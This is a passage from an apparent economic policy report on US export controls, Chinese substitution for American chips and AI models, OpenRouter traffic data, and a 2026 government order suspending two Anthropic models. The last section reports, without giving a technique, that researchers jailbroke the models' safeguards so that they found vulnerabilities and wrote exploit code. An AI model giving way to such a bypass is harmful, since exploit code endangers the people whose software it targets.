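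Like the study of Turkish food exporters, this one uses a triple-difference design. Its comparison groups are uncontrolled chip-related products and sales to other countries. The approximate ranges in the table come from the paper's standard errors.

| Exports of controlled products to China | Estimated change | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| American chips | −22% | −39% to 0% |
| American machines | +19% | −5% to +49% |
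| Other countries' chips | 0% | −12% to +14% |
| Other countries' machines | +66% | +38% to +100% |

Machine exports to China rose by 139% from the EU, 94% from Singapore and 65% from Japan, a combined increase of about $11.5 billion a year. But Taiwan's exports to China fell by 38% for machines and 26% for chips, which Bonnet and colleagues attribute to the Taiwanese chip industry's close ties with American companies.

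Other countries' machine exports rose by 28% after the October 2022 round of American controls and by 74% after the November 2023 round. Most of these extra machines probably did not replace American ones, because American machine exports did not measurably fall. China was buying more machines overall, partly to stock up. The Netherlands and Japan introduced their own controls in 2023, so Chinese factories had reason to order before the rules tightened further.

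China was also building new chip factories with state support. If its subsidies raised demand for the machines that Washington controlled, Bonnet and colleagues would have counted that demand as an effect of the controls. When they allowed for changes in Chinese demand for broader groups of products, the estimated increase fell from 66% to 37%.

American makers may still have missed out on part of the boom. If their exports had grown by 66%, as everyone else's did, instead of 19%, they would have sold about 40% more. This estimate is rough because American companies sell different machines and the 19% could be due to chance. Customs records also show where a machine was shipped from, not who owns the factory. Applied Materials and KLA, two large American makers, have plants in Singapore, so some of Singapore's gain may have been American revenue.

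### How Chinese firms responded to a 2007 rule

In June 2007 the United States began requiring a licence for certain civilian goods if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were for military use in China. The draft rule covered 77 product categories, but BIS dropped 18 after companies objected.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, used the dropped products to build a comparison group. They compared Chinese firms that had imported any of the 59 controlled products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones, and followed both groups until 2013. The estimated effects on the firms that had imported controlled products were:

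| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Imports of controlled products from the United States | −89.5% |
| Imports of controlled products from all countries | −55.4% |
| Research spending | +49.1% |
| Patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patent applications related to controlled products | +65.1% |
| Sales | −3.4% |

Other foreign suppliers replaced only part of the lost American goods. The share of firms importing controlled products from the United States fell by 18 percentage points, while the share importing them from anywhere fell by 10. Roughly half of the firms that stopped buying from America seem to have had another foreign source. That proportion may be lower than for most goods. BIS considered foreign availability when it decided which products to stop controlling, so those it kept controlling were probably harder to find elsewhere.

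The firms' Chinese suppliers also did more research. Those that made controlled products filed 361% more patent applications related to those products, with no significant increase in other patents. The percentage is large because the starting point was low, and it corresponds to a rise from about two related applications a year per hundred suppliers to about nine.

The research results are less certain than the import results. When Liu, Liu and colleagues matched each affected firm with a similar unaffected one, the increase in patents remained statistically significant, but the increase in research spending did not. They also identified suppliers from tax invoice records that begin in 2014. Firms that tried and failed to develop and sell a substitute after 2007 might be missing from those records, so the estimated effect on suppliers may be too large.

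Turning a patent into a competitive product also takes much more work. Liu, Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra research led to lasting improvements in technology or productivity. Their results show that controls can push companies in a targeted country to try to replace American goods, but not how many sales American companies eventually lost to the replacements.

### How a target can shrink while a rival grows

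*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compared 149 Chinese firms on the Entity List with similar unlisted firms. After listing, revenue was 58% lower on average, total assets 36% lower and employment 33% lower. The losses grew with time, with revenue down 35% after one year and 82% after five, although the five-year figure comes only from firms listed before 2020.

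The study found no significant effect on firms' solvency, but this is weak evidence that listed firms survive. It includes only firms with at least three years of accounts after listing, which excludes any that closed sooner. Of the 1,227 listed Chinese firms, 1,078 had too little data to be included.

The sample also provides little evidence about the largest targets. Its firms averaged about ¥700 million (roughly $100 million) in revenue before they were listed. Huawei's revenue is about a thousand times larger.

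These losses can occur alongside the growth in research because the companies that lose their inputs are often not the ones that supply the replacements. Suppose a Chinese server maker buys $100 million of American chips a year and $10 million of chips from a Chinese designer. The designer keeps half its revenue after manufacturing costs, so it has $5 million to spend on a new chip that would cost $30 million to develop.

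A ban then cuts off the American chips. The Chinese chips are slower, so the server maker loses customers and needs only $70 million of chips, and it buys them all from the designer. The server maker is now much smaller, but the designer has $35 million left after manufacturing costs, enough to pay for its new chip. If the chip is good enough to sell abroad, the American supplier has a competitor in other markets too.

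A study of listed firms would record only the server maker's losses. Crosignani and colleagues found that targeted Chinese firms took on new Chinese suppliers, which fits the other half of the example. Government support can also reduce the harm to the target. Albertson and colleagues cite research by Nigmatulina, which found that sanctioned Russian firms increased their revenue because the state gave them more subsidies, contracts and loans.

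Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021, after American controls had cut off its supply of advanced phone chips and it had sold its Honor phone brand. But Huawei also designs AI chips, and it gained customers for them because of the later controls on Nvidia.

### Chinese AI chips in 2026

Huawei now ships almost as many AI chips in China as Nvidia. The market research firm IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips and 572,000 Huawei chips in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia's shipments fell 44% from a year earlier, while Huawei's rose from just over 300,000.

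| Maker | Share of chips shipped in China | Number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% | 678,000 |
| Huawei | 28% | 572,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% | about 140,000 |
| Cambricon | 5% | about 100,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 4% | about 80,000 |
| Hygon | 3% | about 60,000 |

The last four numbers are estimates based on a total market of about two million chips. Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer chips than a year earlier, and Huawei shipped at most 270,000 more, so Huawei's growth equaled at most about half of Nvidia's decline.

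IDC's figure for Nvidia is hard to reconcile with the company's accounts, which show less than $0.9 billion of restricted AI chips sold to China in the quarter to July 2026. Even if Nvidia had sold $0.9 billion in each of two quarters, 678,000 chips would have brought in less than $2,700 each, far too little for a data-centre chip. IDC must be counting other chips too, perhaps unrestricted ones, or restricted ones that reached China through resellers or smugglers. IDC does not say which products it counted, or whether they include the advanced B200 and B300, according to *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网).

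The mix matters because the chips differ so much in speed. By the companies' published specifications, Huawei's Ascend 950 can do about 1,000 trillion calculations a second at the 8-bit precision often used for AI. Nvidia's H20 can do about 300 trillion, its H200 about 2,000 trillion and its B200 about 4,500 trillion. If all of Huawei's chips were Ascend 950s and all of Nvidia's were H20s, Huawei supplied nearly three times as much computing power as Nvidia. If Nvidia's were all B200s instead, Huawei supplied less than a fifth as much.

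Chinese chips are also further behind in training AI models than in running them. Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Chinese makers have more than half of the market, but that Nvidia still dominates the training of the most advanced models. Training is harder to move to new hardware than everyday use of a finished model, because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks and developers have written much of their software for Nvidia's chips. Huawei is trying to remove that obstacle and wants its Ascend chips to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026).

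Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, said in September 2026 that Ascend chips were already outselling Nvidia's in China (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026). IDC's count for the first half of the year does not support him, though Huawei may have overtaken Nvidia since then or may be measuring sales differently. Some analysts expect Chinese companies to supply 90% of China's AI chip market eventually, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. That depends on how many chips Chinese factories can make, which American controls on chipmaking machines are meant to limit.

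### What Washington caused and what Beijing caused

China was trying to replace foreign chips long before the United States restricted them. Its Made in China 2025 plan set a target for Chinese-made chips to take 70% of the home market by 2025. The state's main chip fund put in about $20 billion in its first phase and another $28 billion in a second phase that began in 2019, according to Bonnet and colleagues. Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in October 2018, seven months before the United States added it to the Entity List.

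Some of the growth in Chinese chip production also has little to do with the controls. China's share of world chip output rose by as much as 18 percentage points during 2023. Bonnet and colleagues think the likely reason is new factories planned years earlier. Most of the world's chips are simpler than the ones used for AI, so this growth shows little about China's ability to replace Nvidia.

After a decade of Chinese subsidies and targets, however, Chinese customers were still buying billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's H20 chips a quarter until the US government required a licence to export them. This is strong evidence that American controls, rather than Chinese policy, caused Nvidia's initial loss of sales in China.

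The cause of Nvidia's falling share in China is less clear after August 2025, when Washington began to grant licences again. Beijing promotes local chips and requires Chinese companies to get approval before they import Nvidia chips that American rules allow, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls* (2026). A sale now needs permission from both governments, so the stricter one determines how many chips Nvidia can sell.

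Suppose Chinese companies want 100 Nvidia chips, Washington allows 40 and Beijing allows 30. Nvidia sells 30. If Beijing would have set the same limit anyway, the American rule costs Nvidia no sales, because Nvidia would still sell only 30 without it. If Beijing imposed its limit only because American supply had become unreliable, the American rule ultimately caused all 70 lost sales.

The American controls probably contributed to Nvidia's loss of sales in China, since Beijing restricted purchases only after the controls had interrupted supply and given Chinese chipmakers more customers. But Beijing may have been waiting until Huawei's chips were good enough. In that case the controls brought the loss forward, and their cost is the profit Nvidia would have made in the years before Beijing acted.

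American controls on AI chips give Huawei more customers, but controls on chipmaking machines and advanced memory make it harder for Huawei to supply them. If it becomes hard enough, some Chinese buyers get no chips from anyone, and Huawei gains less in sales than American companies lose.

### Satellites without American parts

American satellite makers had a similar dispute with their government two decades earlier. In March 1999 the United States moved commercial communications satellites from the Commerce Department's control list to the State Department's list of weapons. Congress had ordered the change after investigations into whether American satellite makers had helped China improve its rockets. After the change, a European satellite with a listed American part needed American permission to go to China, even just for launch.

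The French company Alcatel Space, later part of Thales Alenia Space, responded by designing satellites without listed American parts. A Chinese rocket launched one of them, Chinasat 6B, in 2007. According to the figures that critics of the controls usually quote, American companies' share of the world commercial satellite market fell from 83% before the change to 50% by 2008.

The controls cannot explain the whole drop. Customers order only about 20 large communications satellites in a typical year, so a single contract can move a company's share by five percentage points. American makers also did unusually well in the late 1990s because they were building dozens of satellites for Iridium and Globalstar, two satellite phone networks that later went bankrupt. If the 83% includes those satellites, the American share would have fallen even without the controls.

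European companies had other advantages. Mergers had made them larger, and the euro lost more than a quarter of its value against the dollar between January 1999 and October 2000, which made their satellites cheaper. But the exchange rate can't explain why the American share was still low in 2008, because the euro was by then worth far more than at its launch.

Only a handful of satellites used the design without American parts, too few to account for a fall of 33 percentage points. If the controls caused much of the decline, it must have been mainly because other foreign customers, whom the rule was never meant to cut off, became wary of American licences and delays.

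The alternative was also less independent than it looked. Thales Alenia stopped offering the design in 2013, after American officials found that some of its American components were subject to the weapons rules. A year later the United States moved most commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's list, but kept the ban on sending them to China.

### Encryption software in the 1990s

For much of the 1990s the United States allowed companies to export mass-market encryption software only if it was weak. The usual limit was a 40-bit key, which has about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French student broke one in eight days by trying possible values on about 120 computers. Americans could buy software with 128-bit keys, which are far harder to break this way because each additional bit doubles the number of possible values.

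A 1996 report by the National Academies, quoted by Liu, Liu and colleagues, warned that US controls on encryption exports could "stimulate the growth of significant foreign competition". Foreign programmers could already write strong encryption because the mathematics was public. An Australian developer gave away a program that upgraded the export version of Netscape's web browser to full-strength encryption, and the German company Brokat sold strong encryption to banks. In 1999, researchers led by Lance Hoffman at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong encryption.

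The number of products is a poor measure of lost sales, and there are no good before-and-after figures for the encryption market as a whole. In web browsers, the most visible product affected, Netscape and Microsoft together had more than 90% of the world market both in the mid-1990s and after the United States lifted most of the export limits in January 2000. Foreign users kept using American browsers and added the strong encryption that was missing.

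The lasting damage was therefore probably limited to companies that specialised in security, and the controls were not its only cause. The growth of online shopping and banking created demand for encryption everywhere, and some foreign banks and governments preferred local suppliers because they did not want to depend on American software to protect their secrets. A longer restriction might have done more harm, since foreign companies would have had time to build complete products around their stronger encryption.

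### What made substitution fast or slow

Buyers switched fastest when a foreign supplier already had a suitable product. Europe and Japan had long made chipmaking machines, and their exports to China rose clearly within about eight months of a new control. Buyers switched software even faster, because a foreign developer could serve another customer without manufacturing anything. An established satellite maker needed years to replace the American parts in its designs.

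To replace a supplier that has cut off its buyers, another supplier must be able to make enough of its own product. Huawei had an AI chip in 2018 but took eight years to reach 28% of its home market, partly because it lacked manufacturing capacity, which takes years to build and depends on machines that the United States and its allies control. An AI company faces a milder version of this limit because it needs spare servers to take over a rival's customers.

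Whether buyers stay with a new supplier depends partly on how hard it is to switch back. The browser upgrade took minutes to install and was just as easy to remove, so foreign users had little reason to keep it once American companies could sell them the full version. Rewriting training software for Ascend chips is a much larger job. If Nvidia returned to the market, it would have to offer Chinese developers who had done that work enough of an improvement to justify rewriting their software again.

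If allied governments cooperate, they can stop almost all sales by foreign suppliers. In the third countries that Bonnet and colleagues studied, exports of controlled chips to Russia fell by about 93%, and exports of controlled machines fell by about 99%. Much of this was probably due to the sanctions that allied governments imposed together after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Allied controls on machines for China came later and were narrower, and buyers who expected them stocked up first. China may therefore have bought some machines in 2023 that it would otherwise have bought in later years. If so, the 66% increase overstates how much business American companies will lose to European and Japanese ones in the long term.

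Allied cooperation has a drawback for the country imposing the restrictions, however. Buyers that cannot turn to Europe or Japan are left with suppliers in their own country, which get orders that would otherwise have gone to foreign companies. After the 2007 rule, Chinese firms found only limited replacements abroad, and their domestic suppliers began to patent in the technologies that the United States had restricted. A coalition protects American companies from losing Chinese customers to European and Japanese rivals, but it may strengthen Chinese suppliers unless it also denies them the machines and materials they need to expand.

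## AI companies' refusals to serve China and the models users chose

Chinese customers first lost access to leading American AI models through the companies' own decisions rather than a government order. OpenAI blocked connections from China in July 2024. Anthropic went further in September 2025 and stopped selling to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. Chinese models have since taken a large share of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and critics of American restrictions see a connection to the refusals. But American companies have also moved to Chinese models, even though neither refusal was aimed at them.

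### OpenAI's block

OpenAI had never officially served China. Its list of supported places included 188 countries and regions but not China, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba, Baidu, Other Chinese AI Firms Rush to Fill Gap*. Developers in China could often connect anyway because OpenAI enforced its limits lightly, according to the newsletter issue *OpenAI Blocks China, Tests for Human-Level Models, Music Industry Sues AI Startups*.

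In late June 2024 OpenAI emailed users in China that it would block API traffic from unsupported regions starting 9 July, Daily Sabah reported. The block also applied to other unsupported countries, such as Russia and Iran. In a statement to Reuters, quoted in BTW Media's *OpenAI terminates API service to China*, OpenAI gave no reason except that it did not support access from those regions.

The block relied on IP addresses, which show roughly where a device is, so individuals could get around it by changing theirs (TechNode, 2024). Microsoft also kept selling OpenAI's models to eligible businesses in China through its own cloud. If a customer moved from OpenAI to Microsoft, the United States lost little.

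Chinese providers began competing for OpenAI's users within days. They mostly offered free tokens, the pieces of text, often a word or part of a word, by which providers measure and bill usage. These are some of the offers that Pandaily's *OpenAI Cuts Off API Supply to China*, Yicai Global and Daily Mirror's *Chinese developers scramble as OpenAI blocks access in China* reported:

| Provider | Offer to OpenAI's users |
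|---|---|
| Baidu | 50 million free tokens, plus as many as the customer had been using at OpenAI |
| Alibaba Cloud | 22 million free tokens and help with moving |
| Zhipu AI | 150 million free tokens |
| Tencent Cloud | 100 million free tokens |
| 01.AI | Replacement service at half price |

A company that used 10 million tokens a day would have used up Baidu's 50 million in five days, so the promise to match the company's OpenAI usage was probably worth more to it. The offers show that substitutes existed, but not how many customers took them or how much revenue OpenAI lost. Alibaba said its Qwen-plus model already cost far less than OpenAI's GPT-4, and Baidu was already giving away its smaller models, so some customers might have left even without the block.

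### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic's terms also excluded China, but Chinese companies kept using its Claude models through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) prohibited this by barring any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of an unsupported country, wherever the organisation operates. That includes companies "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly" by firms headquartered in such a country. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that the rule could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, among others.

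Anthropic gave several reasons for its refusal. It said Chinese law can force companies to share data or help the intelligence services, whatever their managers want. It also said subsidiaries could use Claude to build products for the Chinese military, or train new models on Claude's answers, which is called distillation, and then compete with American companies.

Anthropic's ban was the first time a major American AI company had publicly excluded customers because of who owned them, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025). Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called it the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China, but OpenAI's block came earlier.

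Ownership is much harder to check than location. Suppose a Beijing company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software firm in London. The Beijing company controls the London firm, although its share of the firm's profits is only 36%. Anthropic's rule presumably covers the London firm, but tracing its ownership could take company records from three countries. The firm might also hide its owner, or its staff might use personal accounts. Such a search is worth its cost only for large customers, not for a $20 subscriber if the check costs $300.

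*Anthropic to Stop Selling AI Services to China-Owned Groups* (Hughes, 2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic expected to lose some business to rivals. Some of that revenue could have gone to another American company. OpenAI blocked access by location rather than ownership, so a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary might have switched from Anthropic to OpenAI.

### What Anthropic gave up

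Anthropic has twice put the cost in the hundreds of millions of dollars. When the company announced the rule, an executive told the Financial Times that the effect on revenue would be in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had chosen "to forgo several hundred million dollars in revenue".

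The executive's figure was a forecast, and Amodei's was also an estimate, though he was describing a decision already taken. Neither said what period his figure covered. They may also have been counting different customers, since Amodei referred to "firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party" and the rule covers Chinese-owned companies in general.

The share of revenue at stake depends heavily on the period, because Anthropic was growing fast. Its annualised revenue, usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12, was $4 billion in July 2025 and more than $9 billion in January 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. By early March it was approaching $20 billion, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Decoder. The table uses $400 million for "several hundred million".

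| What the $400 million might be | Revenue to compare it with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A year's sales, at the time of the rule | $4 billion | 10% |
| A year's sales, in January 2026 | $9 billion | 4% |
| A year's sales, in March 2026 | $20 billion | 2% |
| Sales lost in the six months after the rule | $4.5 billion, if annualised revenue averaged $9 billion | 9% |

If the executive's "low hundreds of millions" meant $200 million a year, the forecast loss was about 5% of revenue at the time. Under most plausible readings of the two statements, it was roughly 2 to 10%.

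Outsiders cannot check either number, and Amodei had a reason to choose a large one. During a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the military use of Claude, he cited the lost revenue as proof that Anthropic puts America's lead in AI ahead of its own short-term interest.

At the 60% contribution margin of the hypothetical AI company in the section on economic models, Anthropic would lose $240 million of profit on $400 million of lost sales. If it was short of servers and recovered 80% of that profit by selling the freed capacity to other customers, it would lose $48 million. Anthropic could also absorb the loss easily because its annualised revenue grew by about $2 billion a month between July 2025 and March 2026, or about $400 million a week.

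In its October 2026 filing for a share sale, Anthropic warned investors that it could suffer losses from new American limits on serving China-linked customers and from Chinese countermeasures against American models, according to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026).

### The 61% figure

OpenRouter lets developers use hundreds of models from competing companies through one account, and it publishes how many tokens each model processes. A widely repeated claim based on this data is that Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% in 2026. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) repeat it in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, but they specify that the 61% is a share of usage "among the top models".

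The two percentages measure different things. The low one matches a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) measured Chinese open-weight models' weekly share of the tokens sent to and returned by all models. That share was as low as 1.2% in late 2024 and close to 30% in some weeks of 2025, and it averaged 13% over the year to November 2025.

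In one week of February 2026, Chinese models processed 61% of the tokens that went through the ten most popular models (5.3 trillion of 8.7 trillion), according to Gülen (2026). This share leaves out traffic to less popular models and counts Chinese models whether or not they are open-weight.

In the week to 22 November 2026, six of OpenRouter's nine most-used models were Chinese and processed 111 trillion tokens, according to 陈 (2026), in *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus*. The three American models in the top nine processed 19 trillion, and OpenRouter's total was 210 trillion. The six Chinese models had 85% of the top nine's traffic but 53% of all traffic. Weekly figures also fluctuate. In that same week, the leading Chinese models' token count fell by 6.7%, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026),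 while the leading American models' count rose by 30%.

In a fairer comparison, which uses all of OpenRouter's traffic at both dates, the Chinese share rose from as little as 1.2% in late 2024 to at least 53% in November 2026. The second figure covers only the six leading Chinese models, some of which may not be open-weight, but the share clearly rose.

### Why traffic is a poor guide to revenue

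Chinese models process many tokens partly because they are cheap. V4 Flash, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, costs $0.14 per million input tokens, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 costs $5.00, according to Park. If customers sent 90% of their input tokens to V4 Flash and 10% to GPT-5.5, OpenAI would still get 80% of what they spent on input.

Spending on OpenRouter differs greatly from traffic. In the week to 22 November 2026, one DeepSeek model processed 65 trillion tokens, more than three times as many as the three leading American models combined. But 陈 reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of the money spent on writing software, the largest use by spending, and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10%.

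American companies can lose share of traffic without losing sales. OpenRouter processed 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026, according to its *State of AI, 2026* (2026). The three leading American models alone now process more than three times what the whole platform did a year earlier. Much of the growth comes from AI agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to finish one task and reread their own work each time. Accounts used by agents sent 79% of tokens in November 2026, up from 19% a year earlier. A developer may let an agent reread a long file 100 times with a cheap model, but would not pay for that with an expensive one. Many of the tokens Chinese models process therefore do not represent sales lost by American companies.

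OpenRouter counts whoever signs up, whereas Nielsen, the American television ratings company to which Minevich (2026) compares it in *The AI 'death zone' is here*, recruits a panel of households to represent the country. OpenRouter's main attraction is easy switching between models, so it probably draws customers who are unusually willing to switch. A bank with a long contract for Claude can buy directly from Anthropic and never appear in the data. Aubakirova and colleagues note that their study misses much of the use inside large companies. It also misses models that people run on their own hardware, which would make its estimate of Chinese models' share too low.

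OpenRouter is a particularly poor source of data on customers in China. Only 5% of its tokens in the study were in simplified Chinese, compared with 83% in English. China was using 140 trillion tokens a day when OpenRouter was processing about 3 trillion, according to *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, an article from SUFE, a university in Shanghai. If OpenAI's former users in China moved to Baidu or Alibaba in 2024, OpenRouter's figures would hardly show it.

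### Did the restrictions cause the shift?

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that American policy drove customers to Chinese models because chip controls forced Chinese developers to build cheaper models and give them away, and cut-offs showed foreign buyers that American services were unreliable. They cite Singapore's national model, which is built on Alibaba's Qwen. But Singapore had access to American services, and it would have had reason to start from an open-weight model anyway. A government that wants its own version of a model needs the parameters, which OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish for their leading models.

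American companies are the best available comparison because OpenAI's block and Anthropic's rule affected almost none of them. Chinese models received 4.5% of these companies' OpenRouter tokens in the first half of 2025. From early February 2026 the share was above 30% every week and peaked at 46%, according to CNBC figures reported by Quartz (2026). Most of this rise came before the June 2026 order that made Anthropic suspend two models, so lost access cannot explain most of it.

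Price is a more likely reason for users to choose Chinese models. An OpenRouter analyst quoted by Quartz said that open Chinese models cost 60 to 90% less than the best American ones. The head of Lindy, an American AI start-up, moved all of the company's traffic to DeepSeek to save money, according to Kitson's *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (2026).

But a low price was not enough. Aubakirova and colleagues found that a model priced 10% lower than another was used only about 0.5 to 0.7% more. At that rate, a model priced 90% lower would be used only 12 to 17% more. This comparison understates the importance of price, because the expensive models were usually better, but it does suggest that customers ignore a cheap model that cannot do the work. Qwen-plus was already cheap in June 2024, yet Chinese open-weight models had almost no share of OpenRouter's traffic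 that autumn. Their share rose when DeepSeek and the Chinese start-up Moonshot released much better models. Low prices probably began to matter once the quality was good enough.

Customers may also want open weights so they can adapt a model, keep their data in-house or choose who runs it. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million scientific articles for the models that researchers used. Among papers that relied on a single family of models, Qwen's share reached 22% in 2026. The share for Llama, the open-weight family from the American company Meta, fell from 12% to 8.6% in a year, and France's Mistral had less than 1%. If researchers had mainly wanted openness, Llama and Mistral should have gained too.

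Dunivin's data also allow a rough comparison between people who had lost official access to American models and people who had not. The table shows the estimated chance that a paper used a Chinese open-weight model, adjusted for the paper's date and field.

| First or last author | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At a Chinese institution | 2.2% | 37.1% |
| Chinese name, no known Chinese institution | 0.6% | 15.4% |
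| No link to China found | 0.3% | 9.2% |

The chance of use rose by 35 percentage points at Chinese institutions and by 9 points among authors with no link to China. The 26-point difference would be the effect of the restrictions only if nothing else had made the groups diverge. In relative terms, use grew more among authors with no link to China (about 30-fold) than at Chinese institutions (about 17-fold).

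Other factors clearly contributed to the difference between the groups. Authors with Chinese names outside China chose Chinese models more often than authors with no link to China, although most of them could still use American ones. Language or professional contacts may explain this, and both would matter even more inside China. Dunivin says the data cannot separate these influences from price, quality and access.

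The restrictions also didn't fully block Chinese researchers' access. Another 15% of the papers from Chinese institutions used open-weight models from other countries, which leaves about 48% that used proprietary models. Some of those models may have been Chinese, but OpenAI's GPT was by far the most common proprietary family across the whole study. Chinese researchers may have used it through Microsoft, a foreign co-author or a connection that disguised their location.

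Fear of a future cut-off is harder to detect, because a customer who leaves out of fear looks like one who leaves to save money. American companies' use of Chinese models may have jumped after the June order, to about 60% of their tokens in July 2026, according to a Bloomberg figure in eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026). But for the first week of July, eWeek also cites an estimate of 63%, while CNBC reported a peak of 46%, so at least part of the difference probably comes from how the analysts counted. The Chinese company Z.ai also released a strong open-weight model, GLM-5.2, the day after the order, and customers might have tried it even if they didn't fear losing Claude.

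The comparison with American companies cannot test Graylin and Rosenwasser's argument about chips, because cheaper Chinese models would attract customers everywhere. Chip shortages may have pushed Chinese developers to make their models more efficient. The shortages also left them with less computing power to train models and serve customers, which would have slowed their growth abroad. AI companies also have commercial reasons to publish their models. Dunivin describes open release as a way to attract developers and weaken established competitors, and Meta released its models openly without facing chip controls.

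### Data that would separate the causes

OpenRouter could use records it already has to test whether fear of cut-offs led users to choose Chinese models. It knows each customer's billing country, so it could publish Chinese models' share of spending by country and week. If fear mattered, that share should have risen more after the June order in countries with reason to expect a cut-off than in the United States. GLM-5.2 became available everywhere at once, so its quality and price alone should have had similar effects in all of these countries.

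Researchers could test Anthropic's rule more precisely by comparing companies just above and just below its 50% threshold for Chinese ownership. A Singapore company with 51% Chinese ownership lost access, while one with 49% may have kept it. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the difference in what they bought a year later would show the rule's effect. Researchers would need data on the companies' spending with every provider, including Chinese ones. They would also have to exclude companies that changed their ownership to get under the threshold and those that Chinese investors controlled with a smaller stake.

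Researchers need different comparisons to measure the effects of price and openness. Several companies often sell access to the same open-weight model, so when all of them cut their prices, any increase in its use is mostly due to price. To isolate the effect of openness, a researcher could look for a developer that releases the weights of a previously closed model without changing the model or what it charges for access. If companies with strict data rules then adopted the model faster than others, openness was probably the reason.

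## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves not to serve China. In June 2026, however, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by switching both off for everyone, including Americans. According to Greenberg Traurig, this was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced available.

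### From launch to return

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Fable was for the general public and blocked many cybersecurity requests. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending software against attacks.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
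|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warns Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that users can get past the safeguards |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's order arrives |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable |
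| 26 June | The government lets Anthropic restore Mythos for some US organisations |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable returns worldwide |

Officials had already spent hours that Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Fable was unavailable for up to 19 days, or slightly longer for customers who bought it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud.

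### The dispute over the bypass

The government acted because of a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had used one to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Officials considered this a serious failure. They said Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked all of Mythos's cyberattack abilities, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A White House official said the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings, We Got This Covered reported. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. Ten days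 before the order, the President had set up a voluntary system for showing new models to the government before release. Sources told Fox Business that officials had clearly told Anthropic that Fable would be the system's first test.

Anthropic disputed most of this. It said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. It objected that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, AI companies could hardly release any.

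Anthropic later tested whether other models could do what Fable had done for Amazon. Every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 and the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If the jailbreak unlocked nothing more, the same capability was readily available abroad, and the order added little security for its cost.

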